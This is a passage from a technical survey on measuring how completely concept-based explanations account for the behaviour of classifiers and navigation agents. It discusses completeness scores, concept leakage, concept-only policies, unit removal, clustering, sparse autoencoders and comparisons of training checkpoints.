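For classifiers, Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, writes completeness as $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$. This means that someone who already knew the concepts $C$ would learn almost nothing more about the label $Y$ from the input $X$. For an agent, the counterpart is

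$$I(a; h \mid c) \approx 0$$

where $a$ is the action, $h$ the hidden state and $c$ the concept values. To account for everything in the hidden state, the concepts would have to determine $h$ itself.

Requiring a list of concepts to determine the whole hidden state is too strict for most purposes. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) calls a representation sufficient for a given quantity if it keeps everything that helps to predict that quantity, and minimal if it keeps nothing else. An agent's hidden state is sufficient for its next action, because the policy has no other input, but nothing in ordinary training makes it minimal. A list that determined the whole state would therefore have to include the colour of the walls and fading traces of old images, even if they never affected a move. The stricter standard makes sense if the concern is what the memory contains,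 for example whether a home robot's memory holds recognisable faces.

Predicting most actions may also be the wrong standard for a particular decision. If the robot is near the stairs on 20 of 10,000 recorded steps, a list of concepts could predict its actions on the other 99.8% without showing what it does near the stairs. Someone deciding whether the robot is safe there needs a list that predicts its actions on those 20 steps, and many more recordings of the robot near the stairs.

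### The completeness score

The usual measure comes from Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*. It compares how well a classifier performs when it has only the concepts with how well it performs normally:

$$\eta = \frac{\sup_m P\big[\,y = \arg\max_k q_k(m(v(x)))\,\big] - a_r}{P\big[\,y = \arg\max_k f_k(x)\,\big] - a_r}$$

Here $x$ is an input, $y$ is its correct label, and $f$ is the intact network, which gives each class $k$ a score. The vector $v(x)$ contains a value for each concept, which measures how strongly the network's activations point along that concept's direction, with low values set to zero. The function $m$ turns these values back into activations, and $q$ is the rest of the network, which turns activations into class scores. The symbol $\sup_m$ means the best possible choice of $m$. In practice, the researchers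 trained a small neural network to serve as $m$. The accuracy of random guessing is $a_r$, so concepts that do no better than guessing score 0.

Four concepts scored 0.97 on a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Since guessing between two classes gives 50% accuracy, this score corresponds to an accuracy of $0.5 + 0.97 \times 0.4 \approx 88.8\%$ from the concepts alone. However, an algorithm had chosen the directions for these concepts partly to maximise this score, an advantage that a list written by people in advance does not have. People interpreted the directions afterwards from the phrases closest to each one.

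The listed concepts can be important even when the score is low. Yeh and colleagues give the example of a model that combines several independent yes/no features with XOR, so that changing any one of them flips the answer. The score is 1 with all the features but falls to 0 if one is missing, because the rest predict the answer no better than guessing.

The researchers also divide the score among the concepts with Shapley values, a method they call ConceptSHAP. A concept's share measures its contribution to prediction, which can differ from its effect on the model's output. Two of the four film-review concepts were negative, with shares of 0.306 and 0.280. Adding phrases typical of the first concept to the reviews lowered the classifier's average output from 0.516 to 0.364, but adding phrases typical of the second lowered it to 0.103. The researchers suggest that the first concept matters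 more for completeness because it detects mildly negative reviews that the second misses.

### Predicting the model instead of the right answer

The score above measures whether the concepts predict the correct label, not whether they predict what the model does. In a two-class task, a classifier and its concept-only version could both be right on 90% of inputs but make their mistakes on different ones. The score would then be 1, even though they disagreed on 20% of inputs.

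Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, avoid this by using the model's own output as the target. Their example is a model that decides on loans. To find out how an applicant's profession affects the decision, it doesn't matter whether the applicant later repaid the loan. With this target, the intact model is always "right". For a model with two outputs and a single yes/no concept, all coded as $+1$ and $-1$, they prove that the best achievable agreement is

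$$S = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2} \sum_{\ell = \pm 1} \big|\,E[f(x) \mid c(x) = \ell]\,\big| \; P(c(x) = \ell)$$

In this formula, $f(x)$ is the model's output and $E$ is an average. Suppose an agent can only move forward ($+1$) or turn ($-1$), and the way ahead is free on 60% of steps. It moves forward on 90% of those steps and on 20% of the others. Its average output is 0.8 when the way is free and −0.6 when it isn't, so $S = 0.5 + 0.5(0.8 \times 0.6 + 0.6 \times 0.4) = 0.86$. This is the accuracy of predicting the agent's actions with the rule "forward if free, otherwise turn", and calculating it doesn't require training anything.

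The formula also shows a weakness of measuring agreement. Suppose the agent instead moves forward on 95% of free steps and on 60% of blocked ones. It turns eight times as often when the way is blocked, but "forward" is still the better guess in both cases. Knowing whether the way is blocked therefore doesn't improve on always guessing "forward", which is right 81% of the time.

Feng and colleagues also show that completeness measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, whereas TCAV is closer to measuring whether the concept is necessary, under certain assumptions about the model's last layer. By "necessary" they mean that the concept is usually present when the model gives a certain output. That is only a correlation, so neither measure replaces an experiment that changes the concept.

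### A version for policies

The nearest published use on agents seems to be *Beyond Rewards* (Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2022), which adapted the framework of Yeh and colleagues to groups of agents. It summarised each episode as a vector and trained a small network to predict from the vector which of five equal classes the episode belonged to. The network was right 54% of the time when the classes were based on how far apart the agents ended up, and 61% when they were based on the agents' total reward, compared with 20% for guessing. These predictions are about whole episodes, and the concepts were clusters found by an algorithm, not properties labelled by a person.

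The following score for single actions is a proposal, not a published measure. It takes the agent's own action as the target, as Feng and colleagues do with a model's output, and asks how often a predictor can match it:

$$\eta_\pi = \frac{A_c - A_0}{A_h - A_0}$$

$A_c$ is the share of test steps on which a predictor that receives only the concept values picks the same action as the agent. $A_0$ is the same share for a predictor that always guesses the agent's most common action, and $A_h$ is the share for a predictor that receives the full hidden state. If the agent always takes its highest-scoring action, $A_h$ is 100%, because the policy layer computes that action from the hidden state. If the agent samples its actions from the policy's probabilities, researchers can still use the highest-scoring action as the target.

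The predictor can choose an action directly from the concepts, without converting them back into a hidden state. If the policy layer is linear and its action weights are linearly independent, every set of action scores can be produced by some hidden state, so skipping the conversion loses nothing. The predictor should be flexible, because a simple one might fail to combine the concepts well and so underestimate how much behaviour they account for. As with probes, it should be tested in rooms that weren't in its training data.

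In an invented example, an agent's most common action is "forward", which it takes on 55% of steps. A predictor that receives target visibility, target distance and free space correctly predicts the agent's action on 82% of steps. Adding visit history raises this to 89%.

| Predictor receives | Agreement with the agent | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (always "forward") | 55% | 0 |
| Three concepts | 82% | 0.27/0.45 = 0.60 |
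| Three concepts and visit history | 89% | 0.34/0.45 = 0.76 |
| Full hidden state | 100% | 1 |

Always guessing "forward" would be wrong on 4,500 of 10,000 steps. The three concepts reduce that to 1,800, and visit history reduces it to 1,100.

The choice of baseline makes a large difference to the score. With six actions, uniform random guessing would be right 17% of the time. Against that baseline, the three concepts would score 0.78 instead of 0.60, and always guessing "forward" would score 0.46 without using any concepts.

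Researchers can also measure the share of uncertainty about the action that the concepts remove, $I(a;c)/I(a;h)$, instead of agreement. This would solve the problem with the agent that turns eight times as often when the way is blocked, because knowing whether the way is free removes about 20% of the uncertainty about its action but doesn't change agreement.

### Frequent actions and decisive ones

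Most steps in an episode are routine, and a few decide whether it succeeds. Suppose the 10,000 steps come from 40 episodes, each ending with one "stop" action that the agent must take to succeed. Mispredicting all 40 stops would lower the score by only $0.004/0.45 \approx 0.01$. The list with a score of 0.76 could therefore leave out everything the agent uses to decide when to stop.

Yeh and colleagues define a separate score for each class, calculated only from examples of that class. For a policy, the simplest equivalent is to report agreement separately for each action. Each action's precision should be reported too, since a predictor could match every stop by predicting "stop" far too often.

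Even the same action can matter more at some steps than at others. Turning left instead of right may be harmless in an open room but lead to the wrong part of the house at a doorway. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, take such consequences into account. They look for concepts that distinguish any two situations in which the same action would lead to different future rewards. Let $Q(s, a)$ be the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The error of a list is the largest difference between two situations that have identical concept values:

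$$\epsilon = \max_{s, s' :\, c(s) = c(s')} \; \max_a \big|Q(s,a) - Q(s',a)\big|$$

The researchers show that the best policy based on the concepts loses at most $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$ in expected reward compared with the best possible policy. This guarantee is weak for long tasks. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the limit is $20{,}000\,\epsilon$, so guaranteeing a loss below 1 would require an error $\epsilon$ below 0.00005. They explain that $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is standard in this kind of theory and hard to improve.

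The idea behind $\epsilon$ is still useful for checking a list of concepts. A completeness score is an average, so a few disastrous mistakes barely affect it, while $\epsilon$ depends entirely on the worst case. A practical compromise is to weight each wrong prediction by how much reward the agent would lose by acting on it. Researchers can measure this in a simulator by returning to the step where the predictor was wrong, forcing the agent to take the predicted action and then letting it continue normally.

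### Stand-ins and other scenes

A list can also score well because its concepts are correlated with something missing from it. In the invented example, visit history raised agreement by 7 points, but perhaps only because it correlates with elapsed time. If adding the step number to the three original concepts raises agreement to 88%, visit history contributes very little. Recording episodes in which the two are less correlated, for example by starting some in rooms with many dead ends, would give a clearer answer.

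Different lists of concepts can have almost the same score. On a dataset of bird photographs, researchers usually work with 112 attributes chosen by hand from 312. Raman and colleagues found that 80 automatically selected attributes performed within 0.6% of the 112. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a list contains the concepts the model relies on.

A completeness score, like the result of an erasure, applies only to the kind of episode tested. Feng and colleagues make this explicit by defining their measures in terms of a distribution of examples. The baseline can also change with the kind of episode. If the agent moves forward on 70% of steps in buildings with long corridors, the baseline there is 70%, and the same agreement of 82% gives a score of only $0.12/0.30 = 0.40$. Reporting the agreement and the baseline along with the score shows which has changed.

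### Concept leakage

So far, the predictor has received the true concept values from the simulator. It could instead receive the values that probes decode from the hidden state. The decoded values often give a higher score, but possibly for a reason unrelated to the concepts.

Researchers discovered the problem in concept bottleneck models, networks that first predict a set of labelled concepts and then use only those predictions to give an answer. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) reports that the predicted concepts contain unintended extra information when they are "soft", meaning probabilities or other continuous values instead of a plain yes or no. For example, a probe might give the target a 93% chance of being visible at one step and 71% at another. Both mean "visible", but the difference could reveal how close the target is or which way the agent is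 about to turn. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) points out that it is wrong to interpret a value containing such extra information simply as the probability that the concept is present.

*Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) explains leakage geometrically, as a result of concept prediction projecting the data onto a smaller space that keeps some of its original structure. The same happens with linear probes on an agent. Each probe's output is a weighted sum of the hidden state, so probes for the 46 values in the ObjectNav list would give the predictor 46 such sums. The choice among six actions at any one step depends on only five such sums. The 46 could therefore contain much of what determines the action, whatever the probes are supposed to measure.

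Even random directions would account for some of the agent's behaviour. If the hidden state varied equally in all 512 directions, 46 random ones would on average account for $46/512 \approx 9\%$ of the variance in an action's score. Real hidden states tend to vary mostly along a small number of directions, so the share could be much higher. A useful control is therefore to calculate the completeness score with 46 random directions in place of the probes. The original score of Yeh and colleagues has the same weakness, because its concept values are also projections of the activations.

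Several papers propose ways to measure leakage. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use separate scores for extra information about the task and extra information about other concepts. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy with predicted concepts exceeds the best possible accuracy with true ones. This is easy to apply to a policy, but leakage can go unnoticed if errors in the decoded concepts cancel out the advantage. The definition in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) avoids that problem:

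$$I(y; \hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

Here $H$ is the remaining uncertainty about the answer $y$, and $c$ and $\hat c$ are the hard and soft concept values. For an agent, $y$ would be its action. Researchers could give one predictor the true labels and another both the true labels and the decoded values. If the second predicts actions better, the decoded values contain information about the action that the true labels lack.

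That extra information isn't always leakage, because agents can be mistaken about their surroundings. Suppose a glass door blocks the way, but the agent's hidden state represents the way as free, and the agent walks into the door. The decoded value, "free", predicts this action better than the true label, "blocked", because it reflects what the agent has represented, which is what researchers studying the agent want to know.

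Converting each decoded value to a plain yes or no helps to separate the two explanations. The agent's mistakes survive the conversion, while most of the fine detail that causes leakage does not. In the invented example with three concepts, the results might look like this:

| Concept values | Agreement | Score |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 82% | 0.60 |
| Decoded, converted to yes/no or coarse ranges | 85% | 0.67 |
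| Decoded, continuous | 94% | 0.87 |

The extra 3 points in the second row could come from cases like the glass door. Researchers can check this by looking at the steps where the label and the decoded value differ. The further 9 points in the third row depend on fine differences between the values and are more likely to be leakage. The fairest estimate of the list's completeness would be between 0.60 and 0.67, not 0.87. This comparison doesn't perfectly separate leakage from legitimate information, because a probe's yes/no errors can also follow a pattern that reveals the action, and rounding a distance removes some legitimate detail.

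Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can benefit models built to use concepts, because real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. He compared two models on the bird photographs with only 22 concepts. The first used only the concepts and identified 47.6% of the birds, while the second could also use 500 unlabelled values and identified 73.3%. The second model predicted the concepts about as well as the first (AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%), and about four of the five most important inputs for each species were the same in both models.

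This is a good argument for allowing leakage in a model that has to be accurate, but also a reason to exclude it when measuring completeness. The gap of almost 26 points is a sign of how much the 22 concepts leave out, and a score that included the leaked information would hide it. The nearly identical AUCs also show that accurate concept predictions are not evidence of a lack of leakage.

### From single steps to whole episodes

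Agreement on single steps doesn't show whether a policy based on the concepts could navigate. If a predictor matches the agent on 89% of steps and its errors are independent, it has only about a 10% chance of matching 20 steps in a row. Some of these errors would be harmless, because the next few moves could correct them. Others would lead to places the agent would never have reached, where the predictor has no training data.

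A stricter test is to let the concepts replace the hidden state for a whole episode. At each step, the predictor receives the current concept values and chooses the action, and researchers compare its success rate and SPL with the agent's. They can also replace only the agent's memory and let it continue to see:

$$h_t = \mathrm{GRU}\big(m(c_{t-1}), [v_t, g]\big)$$

The function $m$ converts the previous step's concept values into a hidden state, which the recurrent unit combines with the new image $v_t$ and the goal $g$ as usual. If the agent navigates as well as before, the concepts contain what it needed to remember. This test separates information the concepts miss about the agent's memory from information they miss about the current image.

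If the concept values come from the simulator, a policy that receives them could easily beat the agent's success rate while behaving nothing like the agent. An ObjectNav agent has to search for its target, but simulator metadata include the target's distance and direction even when the target is behind a wall. A fairer test would use decoded values, converted to yes/no or coarse ranges, and compare routes and failures as well as scores.

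Errors in the decoded values can substantially reduce performance over a whole episode. Raman and colleagues trained policies on concepts for CartPole, a task in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. With three concepts that were 95% accurate, the policy scored 77 on a scale from 0 to 100. With 85% accuracy, no policy scored above 43, however many concepts it had, and policies with only two concepts scored no higher than 38. A concept-only agent may therefore fail because its values are slightly inaccurate, even if its list of concepts is nearly complete. Repeating the test with true labels would help to show whether inaccurate values or missing concepts caused the failure.

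### Policies that have only the concepts

Another way to test a list of concepts is to train new agents that can use only those concepts. If these agents never perform as well as the original agent despite thorough training, the original probably uses something that isn't on the list. If they do perform as well, the concepts are sufficient for the task, but the original agent may solve it in a different way.

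Researchers have built several agents of this kind. *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains policies with concepts chosen by an expert, such as the location of the nearest opponent in a game of tag. The expert can correct a wrong concept value while the agent is running. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) trains the policy and the concept predictions together by minimising

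$$L = L_{\mathrm{RL}} + \lambda L_C$$

where $L_{\mathrm{RL}}$ is the usual loss for earning reward, $L_C$ is the error in the predicted concepts and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Training them together creates an opportunity for leakage, because the agent can earn more reward if its concept values also carry other useful information. A small $\lambda$ does little to prevent this.

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) presents agents that also use relations between objects, which many tasks require. As *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) describes, these agents extract the objects and their properties from the most recent images, calculate relations between the objects, and choose an action from those relations. The last step can be a decision tree, so that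 a person can follow the whole decision. Delfosse and colleagues report that these agents perform competitively. For navigation, this suggests adding relations such as "the bowl is behind the sofa" to a concept list that contains only properties of the agent and its target.

The MiniGrid test by Raman and colleagues is the closest of these experiments to room navigation. An agent crosses a small grid and needs a key to open a door. They started with 44 yes/no concepts based on the positions of the agent, key and door, the agent's direction, whether the door was open and which neighbouring squares were blocked. Their method selected a quarter of these concepts. With true concept values, the resulting policy earned 28% more reward than one based on the best alternative selection method. Policies eventually reached higher rewards when more concepts were allowed, and mainly learned faster when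 the concept values were more accurate.

This gives researchers a second way to measure completeness, which is to train policies on longer and longer lists of concepts and see where the reward stops improving. If it levels off well below the original agent's reward, adding more concepts of the same kind is unlikely to close the gap. MiniGrid is an easy case because a few dozen facts describe everything in the grid that matters. A furnished room contains far more that an agent could use, so even a long list may leave out something important.

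A bottleneck also makes it easy to test whether the policy uses a concept, by changing the concept's value and watching what the agent does. Leakage can undermine this test too. When Espinosa Zarlenga gave leaky classifiers an incomplete list of concepts, some of them hardly improved when he corrected their concept values. They responded once he added a training term that penalised wrong answers when all the concepts had their true values. A policy might need similar training, and researchers should check that it responds to such changes before treating its concepts as an explanation of its behaviour.

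## Searching for concepts the list has missed

Dwivedi and colleagues checked their list of concepts for gaps by removing hidden units from one ObjectNav agent and one PointNav agent. They chose units that weren't relevant to predicting any concept the agent had learned, removed a quarter of them, then half, and measured how well the agents still navigated.

| Agent and score | No units removed | 25% of unexplained units removed | 50% removed |
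|---|---|---|---|
| PointNav, success | 0.879 | 0.865 | 0.578 |
| PointNav, SPL | 0.714 | 0.659 | 0.314 |
| ObjectNav, success | 0.455 | 0.445 | 0.419 |
| ObjectNav, SPL | 0.227 | 0.225 | 0.204 |

They conclude that they hadn't investigated every concept the agents need, and that the removed units might encode the missing ones.

The evidence for ObjectNav is weak. Success fell by 3.6 points, which would be only about 1.6 standard errors if each setting had 1,000 independent test episodes. The PointNav drop is much larger, and the agent's routes also got worse. The average efficiency of successful episodes, calculated by dividing SPL by success, fell from 0.81 to 0.54 after the removal. The removal took away something important, but not necessarily a concept missing from the list.

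### Other explanations for the drop

The removal may simply have done general damage. Dwivedi and colleagues report randomly removing up to 50 of the 512 units, but the removals of unexplained units seem to have been larger. They don't say how many units counted as unexplained. If there were 400, half of them would be 200, four times the largest random set.

Fixing unit $i$ at its mean $\bar h_i$ changes an action's score by $w_i(\bar h_i - h_i)$, where $w_i$ is the unit's weight in the policy layer. If these changes are independent and have a typical size $s$, removing $n$ units shifts the score by about $s\sqrt{n}$. Removing 200 units would then shift the score twice as much as removing 50, and up to four times as much if the changes tend to have the same sign. The recurrent unit also carries the disturbance into the next step. Finding that the removal of 50 units is harmless is therefore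 weak evidence that removing 200 would be.

The unexplained units may also have contained redundant copies of listed concepts that the trees did not need. A concept can also be spread across so many units that a unit-by-unit search misses it. Suppose each of 100 units contains the target's distance plus independent noise with five times its standard deviation. Each unit correlates with the distance at only 0.20, but the average of all 100 correlates at 0.89. Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that they studied units individually and that several together might encode something. This explanation is especially plausible for PointNav, where removing just six target-distance units caused a drastic drop.

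Even a harmless removal wouldn't have shown that the list was complete, because a missing concept could share its units with a listed one. Dwivedi and colleagues suggest that irrelevant units could be deleted to make an agent smaller, or reused for another task. The 25% removal in ObjectNav supports this, but the same removal in PointNav lowered SPL by 8%.

A better test would restore the listed concepts after the removal and see whether the agent recovers. Researchers could show the same images to an intact copy of the agent and use probes to decode the concepts from its hidden state, rounding the decoded values to yes/no or coarse ranges to limit leakage. They would give these values to the damaged agent's policy layer as extra inputs and retrain only that layer. They would repeat the test after removing many random sets of units, each with the same number of units as the original set and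 similar variance.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Retraining the policy layer is enough, without the extra inputs | The removal mainly disturbed the action scores |
| The agent recovers only with the listed concepts as inputs | The removed units held copies of those concepts |
| The agent doesn't recover, and neither do agents that lost random sets | Losing so many units damages the memory in general |
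| The agent doesn't recover, but agents that lost random sets do | The removed units held a concept missing from the list |

Even the last result wouldn't identify the missing concept. To do that, researchers need a way to generate candidates.

| Procedure | What goes in | What comes out | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement analysis | A concept-only predictor and recordings of the agent | Steps the concepts can't explain | A listed concept can stand in for a missing one |
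| Clustering | Hidden states | Groups of similar steps | The groups follow whatever varies most |
| Sparse autoencoder | A very large number of hidden states | Features that are active on a few steps each | A feature may have no meaning, or may mix things that always occur together |
| Checkpoint comparison | Versions saved before and after an improvement | Steps or features that changed | Many things change at once |

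### Steps where the concepts predict the wrong move

The easiest place to look is the output of a completeness test. In the previous section's invented example, a predictor with four concepts matched the agent on 89% of 10,000 steps and was wrong on the other 1,100. A researcher could watch 100 of these and compare them with 100 steps where the predictor was right. Suppose a doorway is in view on 45 of the mismatched steps and 12 of the matched ones, while a sofa is in view on about half of both. This makes the doorway, not the sofa, a candidate for a missing concept, although the sofa would have looked more likely from the mismatched steps alone.

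The researcher can then write a labelling rule for "a doorway is in view", add the concept to the predictor's inputs and measure agreement in rooms that were not used in the search. If agreement rises from 89% to 92%, the new concept accounts for 300 of the 1,100 mismatches. The test needs new rooms because anyone who watches 100 clips for long enough will see some pattern in them, and that pattern may not hold elsewhere.

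Pairs of steps are often easier to interpret than single steps. If two steps have the same concept values but the agent turned left at one and went forward at the other, the list must lack whatever made the difference. The cause may not be in the current image, so it helps to watch the preceding steps too.

Many mismatches are weak evidence of a missing concept. If the agent gave "left" a probability of 0.51 and "right" 0.49, predicting "right" doesn't suggest that a concept is missing. Researchers should start with the steps where the agent strongly preferred its own action to the predicted one. The larger weakness, which completeness scores share, is that a listed concept can stand in for a missing one. If the agent heads for worktops and the bowls are always on worktops, a predictor given the bowl's direction will rarely be wrong, even if worktops aren't on the list.

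### Grouping similar hidden states

Clustering doesn't need a list of concepts. An algorithm such as k-means divides the recorded hidden states into a chosen number of groups so that each state is close to the average of its group. Researchers then watch the steps nearest each average and try to say what they have in common.

The groups tend to follow whatever varies most, which may be the goal category or the time since the start. A concept that affects only a few directions of the hidden state can be decisive for behaviour and still have no influence on the grouping. One remedy is to remove what the list already explains. Researchers can train a model $\hat h(c_t)$ to predict the hidden state from the concept values and cluster only the remainder:

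$$r_t = h_t - \hat h(c_t)$$

In *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, Pandev (2025) clustered the internal states of five agents in procedurally generated environments. One agent, which combined a transformer with a curiosity reward, had compact and structured representations. This student project is modest evidence, and compact clusters may not correspond to anything a person could name.

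*Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* treats a maze-navigating agent and its maze as one dynamical system and finds stable cycles that the system settles into. It then uses canonical correlation analysis to compare measurements of the agent's internal activity with measurements of its behaviour. This method finds the weighted sums of each set that correlate most strongly with each other. Internal activity and behaviour were closely aligned, and disturbing the most informative internal dimensions sharply reduced navigation performance.

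This method finds the directions that matter in an agent's internal activity without first naming them, so it can help check a list of concepts for gaps. If the known concepts can't predict the agent's position along one of these directions, the list is missing something. But some alignment between internal activity and behaviour is inevitable, because the activity produces the behaviour. The method also depends on how the researchers chose to describe behaviour.

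### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for many small patterns instead of a few large groups. It rewrites each hidden state $x$ as a sum of learned directions $u_i$, most of them with a weight of zero:

$$\hat x = b + \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)\,u_i, \qquad L = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{m} \alpha_i(x)$$

Each direction is a feature, and $\alpha_i(x) \ge 0$ is its activity. The number of features $m$ is usually several times the length of the hidden state. The first term of the loss penalizes reconstruction error, and the second keeps most features inactive. Training needs no concept labels, so the features can include things nobody thought of.

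Finding out what the features mean is the hard part. In *Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders*, Tan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied a small transformer policy trained with reinforcement learning to play the Game of Hidden Rules. The agent clears a board of nine objects by assigning each to one of four buckets. A hidden rule determines the correct bucket for each shape, and the agent learns only whether each move was accepted. No shape had the same correct bucket under both of the two possible rules, so the agent's first move was a guess.

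The researchers labelled the agent's decisions by shape and bucket, but one feature was more interesting than either label. It was active when the agent began an episode by putting a circle in bucket 1, which succeeded about half the time. They interpret it as part of a strategy in which the agent tests one rule and switches if it fails. The feature may represent such a test, or only the combination of an opening move, a circle and bucket 1. The researchers analysed saved hidden states without changing them, so their results can't distinguish these readings or show that the agent uses the feature.

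Their scores also show how easily a group of features can look better than it is. For the bucket concepts, they selected features that were right at least 80% of the time. Recall was perfect, meaning at least one selected feature was active on every decision where the concept applied. But the concept applied on only 51.3% of the decisions where at least one was active, because each feature added its own false alarms.

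*Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (Ahmed, Nag and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter naming rule for three models that control robot arms. The researchers fixed a list of concepts in advance, such as "bowl grasped" and "gripper closing next". A feature received a concept's name only if the concept was true on at least 90% of the steps where the feature was active. The name then had to pass again on new episodes, with at least 50 activations spread over at least five episodes and no more than half of the activations from any one episode. On OpenVLA, the researchers tried the same rule on single neurons, random directions, shuffled labels and an autoencoder trained on an untrained copy of the model. None of these produced a name that passed both tests.

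This rule prevents wishful naming, but it can't reveal a concept that isn't on the list. Ahmed and colleagues ran into this limit when they tried to diagnose failures. Their features detected failures very well, with an AUC of 0.991 on π0.5. Yet when a language model used the record of named features to classify the failures, it identified the correct type in only 15 of 48 cases on OpenVLA. A simple rule applied to the same record did about as well. The researchers therefore attribute the poor diagnoses to the list, which didn't cover enough phases of the task.

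One could search for missing concepts by looking for features that change the robot's behaviour but have no name. Ahmed and colleagues already have the necessary test, in which they held one feature at 1.5 times its highest recorded activity while OpenVLA controlled the arm. For 12 of 14 movement concepts, the share of steps in the named direction rose from at most 25% to at least 92%, while steering along random directions raised it by no more than 8 percentage points. Unnamed features that passed a similar test would be strong candidates for the list.

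In the same test on π0.5, holding the feature named for movement along $+x$ at a high value reduced the share of steps in that direction from 36% to 6%. The name was accurate as a prediction, but a researcher who relied on it alone would have expected the opposite effect.

Features can also be tied to particular scenes. Ahmed and colleagues describe a study by Swann and colleagues in which most features were active only in a narrow set of episodes, and on OpenVLA fewer than one in 200 were general. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to averaging all the tokens in a frame before training, and argue that training on each token's vector separately yields many general features. Random starting values matter less, since two autoencoders trained on OpenVLA from different starting values shared 81% to 83% of their named features.

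More recordings from the same scenes won't separate two things that always occur together. Grant and colleagues point out that an object and its usual location vary together in every learned feature, so steering one feature can't show which of them matters. To separate them, they had to insert activations from one task into π0.5 during another. The arm followed the first task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, even though the camera showed a different scene. It was following absolute coordinates, which a list of objects and actions would have missed. A navigation study could similarly rearrange the furniture between recording and replay.

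An autoencoder also loses some of the information in the activations. The one for OpenVLA's spatial tasks left 22.3% of the variance unexplained in new starting positions. This loss may matter, since π0.5's performance collapsed even after a nearly perfect reconstruction. Grant and colleagues found that substituting the reconstructed activations in the original OpenVLA reduced success to zero at every layer except the last, because the model's actions are discrete and small errors can select the wrong one.

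Training an autoencoder requires a lot of data. Häon and colleagues avoided autoencoders partly for this reason and partly because the results depend on the dataset. Ahmed and colleagues used 3 to 4 million vectors for each set of OpenVLA tasks. If an autoencoder had four features for each of 512 units, the 28,000 training steps of Dwivedi and colleagues would provide only about 14 vectors per feature. The need for data is less of an obstacle in a simulator, where researchers can record millions of steps without labelling them.

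**Starting from failures.** Researchers can use episode outcomes to decide which of thousands of features to examine first. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) records activations from the image tokens along with each episode's result, then separates features associated with a type of failure it calls state hallucination from those associated with clean successes. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains an autoencoder with 2,048 features on 500 episodes to look for patterns of success and failure.

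For a navigation agent, this could reveal a feature that is active whenever the agent circles the same table. But failed episodes are usually longer, so a feature that tracks elapsed time would also appear on the list. Ahmed and colleagues checked for this problem in their failure detector by comparing it with an alarm based only on the length of the attempt. That alarm went off 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while their detector took 10 to 28.

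### Comparing versions of the same agent

An agent's training history can narrow the search. If the agent's success rate jumps between two saved versions, whatever it learned in that interval is a good candidate for a missing concept. Researchers can run both versions along the same recorded paths and look for steps where only the later one chooses a sensible action. Dwivedi and colleagues tracked their concepts over training, but tracking can only show which listed concepts improved.

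*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* reports that the Sokoban agent's two planning concepts emerged largely within the first 50 million of 250 million training steps, so comparing two versions from late in training would have missed most of that change. The researchers also had to train new probes for every version, because the probes' labels depended on what the agent would do next and each version behaved differently.

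Häon and colleagues compared versions of a robot-arm model before and after training on a specific robot. They counted how often each word or action token appeared among the top associations of the model's neurons, then tested which counts had changed significantly. Almost all the significant changes involved action tokens. Common words from the task instructions became only 1.2 times more frequent. This kind of comparison is quick and needs no new recordings, but it can't reveal concepts that have no word in the vocabulary.

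Two versions of an agent differ in many ways. The later one may have learned both to recognise doorways and to turn more smoothly, and either change may have raised its success rate. A candidate concept found by comparing them therefore has to pass the same editing tests as any other.

### Useful concepts without a human name

The best example of a search that didn't depend on human vocabulary is a study of AlphaZero, a chess program that learned by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for ideas in AlphaZero that strong players don't already have. They began by choosing positions in which two versions of the program, 75 rating points apart, preferred different moves.

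AlphaZero explores possible continuations before it moves. For each position, the researchers compared the activations $z_t^+$ along the continuation it chose with the activations $z_t^-$ along a worse one. They then looked for the sparsest direction $v$ that ranked the chosen line higher at every depth:

$$\min_v \lVert v \rVert_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \ \text{ for all } t \le T$$

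A vector of zeros also satisfies this condition, so in practice the inequality needs a positive margin. Using several rejected lines per position reduced the chance of finding a meaningless direction. The researchers also reversed the inequality to cover plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece. In tests on known concepts, about 10 examples were often enough to find the direction for a chess piece.

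The method produced many candidates, so they discarded those that couldn't be taught. For each concept, they chose positions that exemplified it and in which an earlier version of AlphaZero rarely found the right move. They trained this earlier version to imitate the final version on those positions, then tested it on other positions with the same concept. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

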